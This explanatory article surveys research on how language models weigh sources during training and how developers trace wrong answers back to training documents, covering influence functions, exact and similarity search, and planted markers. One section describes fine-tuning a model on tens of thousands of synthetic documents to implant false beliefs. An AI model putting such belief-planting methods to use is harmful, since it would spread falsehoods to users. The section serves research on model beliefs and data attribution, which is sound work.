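The more a definition's gradient and its question's gradient point in the same direction, the more learning the definition improves the model's answer. In the first stage, this alignment helps when the definition is right and hurts when it is wrong. Training may therefore lead to parameters where the gradients are better aligned for definitions with tag A, which are right, than for those with tag B, which are wrong.

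The researchers measured the alignment for the new aliases before the model had trained on them and found that it was indeed higher for tag A. Earlier theory predicts that small batches encourage alignment, which fits the batch-size results. It is still unclear what causes the alignment.

The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model may store definitions with the two tags in slightly different ways, and learn to use those with tag A when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity during a question, which tag had introduced the alias. The classifier failed with the usual word order, so the model probably does not look up the tag when it answers. It might instead retrieve only from where definitions with tag A are stored, and so retrieve nothing useful for the others.

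Both explanations could be right, since the first concerns how training produces the preference and the second how the finished parameters hold it.

### When credible names make no difference

A later experiment seems to point the other way. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how deeply a model can come to believe a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each of 24 claims, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on the mixture.

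To test whether credibility matters, they had a language model rewrite the documents in four ways:

| Change to the documents | Effect on belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions | No difference |
| Believable but invented people and institutions | No difference |
| No affiliations or other signs of credibility | No difference |
| Everyday words instead of technical language | Lower on some tests |

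The last result is hard to interpret because the rewriting also made the documents more generic. Belief in the claim increased when the documents stated it directly and agreed with each other, and the model applied the claim more widely when the documents were more varied. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect.

A model gave extra weight to a random tag in one study and ignored famous institutions in the other. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

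The most important difference between the studies may be feedback. The model in the 2024 study could learn from thousands of questions that one tag was reliable and the other wasn't. Slocum and colleagues gave their model no such feedback, so any trust it had in particular institutions would have had to come from pretraining, where documents usually have no source labels.

You also can't tell much about who published a document from a name inside it. Anyone can write that researchers at Harvard have found something, and people who spread false health advice often do. A model that has read a lot of web text may have learned that such names are weak evidence. The tags in the earlier study were more like a domain name than a quoted expert, because they always stood at the start of a definition and always meant the same thing.

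Repetition could have hidden a small effect. In a separate test by Slocum and colleagues, models usually came to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so with 40,000 the model may have believed many of the claims about as firmly as it could, whichever source was named. In the 2024 study, by contrast, the model saw a single one-line definition of each new alias ten times.

Slocum and colleagues put the same marker in front of every synthetic document, which kept the model from bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations. The marker also gave all the documents the same source label, whichever institutions they mentioned. If models respond mainly to labels that group documents, as the scrambled domains suggest, all four versions would have looked to the model like the same source.

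Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. A developer could do so by fine-tuning a model on a few hundred invented claims, each appearing in a handful of documents. Some runs would put a real domain in front of the text, and others would name the same publisher inside it. If only the domain changed how readily the model treated the claims as true, the likely reason would be the label's position and consistency. If neither label made a difference, the model probably needs feedback on which sources are right. MeCo models would be good subjects because they have already been trained on billions of tokens of text with real domains in front.

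### Named sources in a prompt

It is much easier to test how finished models treat sources in a prompt. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. GPT-4o wrote these documents in the style of seven sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* down to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy texts, and each document had a web address to match its source. The prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

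The test has three tasks:

- **Ignoring a bad source.** The model sees one unreliable document that answers a question, along with 15 irrelevant web pages, and should say that it does not know. Every model got this wrong more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the unreliable answer nearly always.
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different answers, such as two figures for an agency's budget. Models did much better here.
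- **Filtering.** The model writes a factual summary from a good source and a bad one, and loses marks if it includes a fact that only the bad one contains.

Models that reason step by step before answering did better on all three tasks, but larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family. When asked directly, all the models could say which sources were more trustworthy, but they often failed to act on that knowledge. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, a 2026 benchmark, measures this error separately. The models in the SMeL Test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

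It is also unclear how much the models relied on the source's name. Each document's style changed along with its address, and fan fiction is easy to recognise without an address. Ahdritz and Kleiman ran a second version of the contradiction task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable outlet. They added an invented detail, such as a shirt colour, to both articles. The models made more mistakes on these pairs, perhaps because the paired articles were more alike in style.

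These tests are weak evidence about training. A model can rate *Britannica* as reliable because many people have written that it is, without having learned more from *Britannica*'s own pages. The same problem arises when researchers compare a model's ratings of news outlets with professional ratings, as in *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), because the model's pretraining data may include the professional ratings or articles based on them.

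In a prompt, the model sees a claim and its source together, often with an instruction to be careful. In ordinary pretraining, the source label is usually missing and there is no such instruction. The two situations differ even when the labels are the same. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues placed each definition directly before its question, the model learned to use definitions with tag A and ignore those with tag B, even for aliases it had never seen. It did this by reading the tag in the prompt, which it cannot do when it answers from memory.

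Models also hold claims from a prompt less firmly than claims learned in training. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in a model's instructions, the model often used the claim but gave it up when another model argued against it. Models that had learned the same claim from training documents mostly kept defending it. So a model that handles sources well in a prompt could still have learned false claims from unreliable sources during training.

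## Tracing a model's answer back to its training data

When a model gives a wrong answer, its developer may want to find the source responsible and correct or remove it. Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate which training examples caused a given output.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, set up cases in which they knew the cause of a model's answer. They changed some of the answers in a set of short factual statements, for example from Italy to Canada, and fine-tuned language models on the statements. In one of the false statements, caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, came from Canada. After this training, a model answered that Pietro Ferrero had died in Canada, although the answer in the original data was Italy.

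A developer could ask which training documents contain this claim, which ones resemble it, and which ones caused the answer. The researchers had kept the Ferrero question out of the training data, so perhaps no document contains the claim. Statements about where other people died resemble it. The statement about cheese shares almost no words with the claim, but it probably helped cause the answer.

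### Searching for the exact words

Finding documents that contain a claim is the easiest of these tasks, if the developer has the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a search tool for the Olmo models. For Olmo 2, it covers all 3.2 billion training documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool is fast because its makers indexed the training text in advance. The index lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. Software can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions.

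For each answer, the tool goes through four steps:

1. From every starting point in the answer, it finds the longest passage that also appears word for word in the training data. It ignores passages that run past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the passages least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long and contain rare words. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, would keep 23.
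3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It ranks these documents by how many words they share with the whole question and answer.

The search took 4.5 seconds on average. Most pretraining documents come with their web address, so the developer can trace a false sentence to the site that published it.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. A page may quote a false claim to refute it, and a model can produce a common phrase without learning it from any particular page. The search also misses claims that are worded differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the search on program code with renamed variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below another method at ranking the true source. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short pieces that appear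 in many files.

### Searching for similar documents

Similarity search can find a claim even when it is worded differently. A classic method called BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Newer methods use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how well such methods find the document behind an answer. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things, then further trained nine existing models on these articles and rewritten versions of them. Each article came with five questions that the models had not seen in training. They also made decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but left out or changed the facts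 needed to answer the questions.

They compared eleven standard search methods with their own ranking model, which they had trained on answers with known sources. A method succeeded if its top ten results included the right article or a faithful rewrite of it. The table shows how often the methods succeeded.

| Form of the question | Best standard method, nine models | Trained ranker, nine models | Trained ranker, TinyLlama | Trained ranker, Llama 3.1 8B |
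|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 63.4% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% | 55.9% | 63.5% |
| Many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% | 18.6% | 18.2% |

For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, swapping words cut the success rate from 78.2% to 23.8%. This was a harsher test than ordinary paraphrasing, because the researchers replaced words with unrelated ones and supplied a key to their meaning. The rate may have fallen partly because the model answers such questions badly, which gives the ranker less useful information. The drop was smaller for Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters, but size does not fully explain the difference, since Mistral, with 7 billion, fell from 77.7% to 35.5%.

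The results on indirect questions are more worrying, since real users ask such questions and every method did badly on them. The ranker's advantage on plain questions also varied. For TinyLlama, an ordinary embedding search using both the question and the answer reached 77.1%, almost as good as the ranker. And the methods had to search only a few thousand articles and their variants, far fewer than a pretraining collection contains.

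Li and colleagues test whether a method finds text that supports the answer. They did not remove documents and retrain the model, so their test does not show that a highly ranked document caused the answer, and they do not claim that it does.

### Estimating which documents caused the answer

A developer could test for a cause by removing one document, training the model again and asking the same question. Doing this for every document would take billions of training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics in 2017, estimate the result from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of training document z on answer z′ as

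I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(z′) are the gradients of the loss on the document and on the answer, each a list with one number per parameter. The superscript T means the formula combines the two lists into a single number. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat, because removing a document moves the parameters further in those directions.

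A positive score means that the model would give the answer a lower probability if it had been trained without the document. With n training documents, removing one with score I is predicted to raise the loss on the answer by I/n.

For example, suppose a model with one parameter learns the average of 100 numbers, which is 5, and one of the numbers is 9. Its loss on any number is half the squared error, so H is 1. To estimate how much the 9 helps the model predict 9, we multiply the two gradients, both 5 − 9 = −4, to get 16. We then divide by 100, the number of training examples, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will raise the loss by 0.16. When we remove it, the average falls to 4.96 and the loss rises from 8 to 8.162, very close to the prediction.

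#### Why this is costly and noisy

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 64 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. The crudest approximation leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly.

Every document also needs a gradient with one number for each of the model's parameters. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the index for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes. At that rate, an index of Olmo 2's training data would take up about 750 terabytes.

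The formula assumes that training stopped at a point of lowest loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. Chance also affects the results a great deal. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) notes that an example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next.

Long documents distort the scores too, because they often have large gradients. When Chang and colleagues used unscaled gradients, a passage stating the fact appeared in the top ten for only 1.5% of facts. Scaling all gradients to the same magnitude raised this to 39.3%. But scaling can favour very short texts instead. In Sindlinger and colleagues' results for facts, 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

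#### The documents that state a fact may not be the ones that matter

Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts to compare their influence method, TrackStar, with BM25 and an embedding search called Gecko. To test influence, they trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on each top-ranked passage and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
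|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Word search was best at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the model more. The test of this change adds a passage instead of removing one, so it cannot show that the model would have answered differently without that passage.

The researchers also traced 1,592 wrong answers. TrackStar found a passage supporting the answer for only 28.5% of them, and many of those answers were not really wrong. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. For most of the rest, the top passages mentioned only part of the claim, which suggests that the model was guessing. In these cases there may be no false document to remove, and adding correct information would help more.

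### From a wrong answer to a source

The Ferrero example shows how a developer might combine these methods. Exact search may find nothing, while similarity search returns other statements about deaths. Gradient similarity compares how the model learns from each example, so it can also find the cheese example. When Jiao and colleagues tested gradient similarity on Llama 3.1 8B, an example with the relevant false answer nearly always ranked first.

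They then removed the ten top-ranked examples for each changed answer, retrained the models and asked the questions again. The table shows how often the models still gave the false answer.

| Method used to choose the examples | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Similarity of the model's internal activity | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradients, unscaled | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
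| Gradients, scaled to the same length | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |

The researchers chose questions to which the models gave the false answer every time before the removal. The table has no comparison with removing ten examples at random. The training data contained about 60 false examples per changed answer on average, so most of them remained. Some of the fall may therefore be due to retraining alone, which can change answers by chance. The gap between 1.0% and 27.3% is better evidence that the choice of examples mattered, though the researchers repeated the questions but not the training.

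These examples had no source labels. Suppose the developer's own records show that 20 suppliers each provided 5% of the data, and that eight of the ten top-ranked examples came from one of them. By chance, fewer than one would. The developer reads more of that supplier's statements about Italy and finds the same error. To test whether the supplier is responsible, the developer could train three versions of the model, each with several random seeds:

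| Training data | False answers to 100 new questions about Italy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 44 |
| Without the suspected supplier | 3 |
| Without the same number of random examples from other suppliers | 43 |

This test is a source ablation applied to a single answer. With these invented results, the supplier is very probably the cause. If the second figure had stayed near 40, other suppliers might have had the same error, or the ranking might have been wrong.

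Retraining is affordable for a small fine-tuning set. For pretraining data, a developer would have to use a smaller model or repeat only the last part of training. Gu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a small model may never learn a rare fact that a large one does, so finding no effect in the small model would not rule out the source's influence on the large one.

#### Other removal tests

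Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, removed the documents that various methods ranked highest and retrained a model eight times for each result. At the largest number of removals, accuracy on the facts in question fell by 8% when the documents were ranked by TRAK, an influence method, and by 40% after the researchers changed how TRAK measures loss.

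The usual loss gives a token a tiny gradient once the model predicts it confidently. At 99% probability, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be under the new measure. A document's most important words, such as the answer itself, may therefore barely affect its score. The size of the improvement suggests that some earlier failures came from the method rather than a lack of evidence in the data.

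*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also reports retraining from scratch with selected documents removed. The traced text was less likely after removing the documents chosen by the paper's method than after removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar.

Influence methods can still point to the wrong documents. When Jiao and colleagues searched for unsafe training examples, they included safe refusals of similar requests in the data. The gradient methods misidentified many of the refusals as unsafe, while classifiers built to detect harmful text were largely unaffected. A developer who deleted the top-ranked examples without reading them could make the model less safe.

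### When no single document is responsible

Copies can hide a document's contribution just as they can hide a source's. If fifty documents state the same false claim, an influence function may correctly score each one near zero, even though together they caused the model's answer.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by fine-tuning a model on invented facts. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in fifty differently worded ones. EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that imitated the question's form but were about something else reduced TRAK's success to almost zero. Several methods became nearly perfect on this task when they used the new loss and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. But the invented names made it unusually easy to match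 questions with documents, and BM25 did well throughout.

When a claim is repeated, it makes more sense to remove the documents that contain it as a group. Grouping by claim would work better than grouping by source because several sites may carry the same claim, provided the search finds every version of it.

An answer can also combine many documents, none of which states it. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that linked the two parts of each fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed many sentences that mentioned only one part. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter may have missed some wordings, and the researchers trained each model only once, but the second model could evidently still get many answers from other text. Even for the facts it did lose, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only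 one part of the fact, and 19% mentioned both.

Chang and colleagues give an example of such a route. Their model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top-ranked passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. A guess like this could be wrong even if every document behind it were true.

### Planting identifiers before training

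A developer can mark data before training instead of reconstructing its path later. Pang and colleagues describe methods that add a marker to each source and then look for it in the model's output. The developer attributes the output y to the source T₀ whose marker T₀′ has the highest probability given that output, P(T₀′ | y).

For example, a developer could put a unique code after every paragraph from a health website. If the model later repeats a wrong dose followed by that code, the developer knows which site to examine first. As with watermarks, this is more direct evidence than tracing afterwards, but markers have several requirements:

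- The developer has to add them before training, so they cannot help with an existing model.
- Each source needs its own marker, and filtering must not remove it.
- The model has to see a marker often enough to learn it, and many small sites supply too few documents for that.
- The marker has to appear in the answer and survive any later rewriting. Ordinary answers would not usually include a code, so the developer might have to train the model to give one. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that trained models to cite their pretraining documents.

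Even then, a model might attach a familiar code to a claim it learned elsewhere, much as chatbots sometimes invent references. Retraining the model without the marked source would still be the stronger test.

### When the training data is closed

Liu and colleagues' tool works for any model whose provider has the full training data, so a company could use it privately. Outsiders usually can't use it because they don't have the data, and the summaries that disclosure laws require name some datasets and websites but not individual documents.

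*Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026) explains that many systems retrieve web pages while answering and can cite them. The links in a chatbot's answer show where a reader can check a claim, but not where the model learned it.

Outsiders can search Common Crawl for likely sources of a model's answer, as the researchers who traced "vegetative electron microscopy" did. But the developer may have filtered out the pages they find, and they cannot retrain the model without those pages to see whether the answer changes. With the model's parameters, they could compute an influence score for any suspected document, but the score would not show whether the document was in the training data, because the formula gives a score either way.
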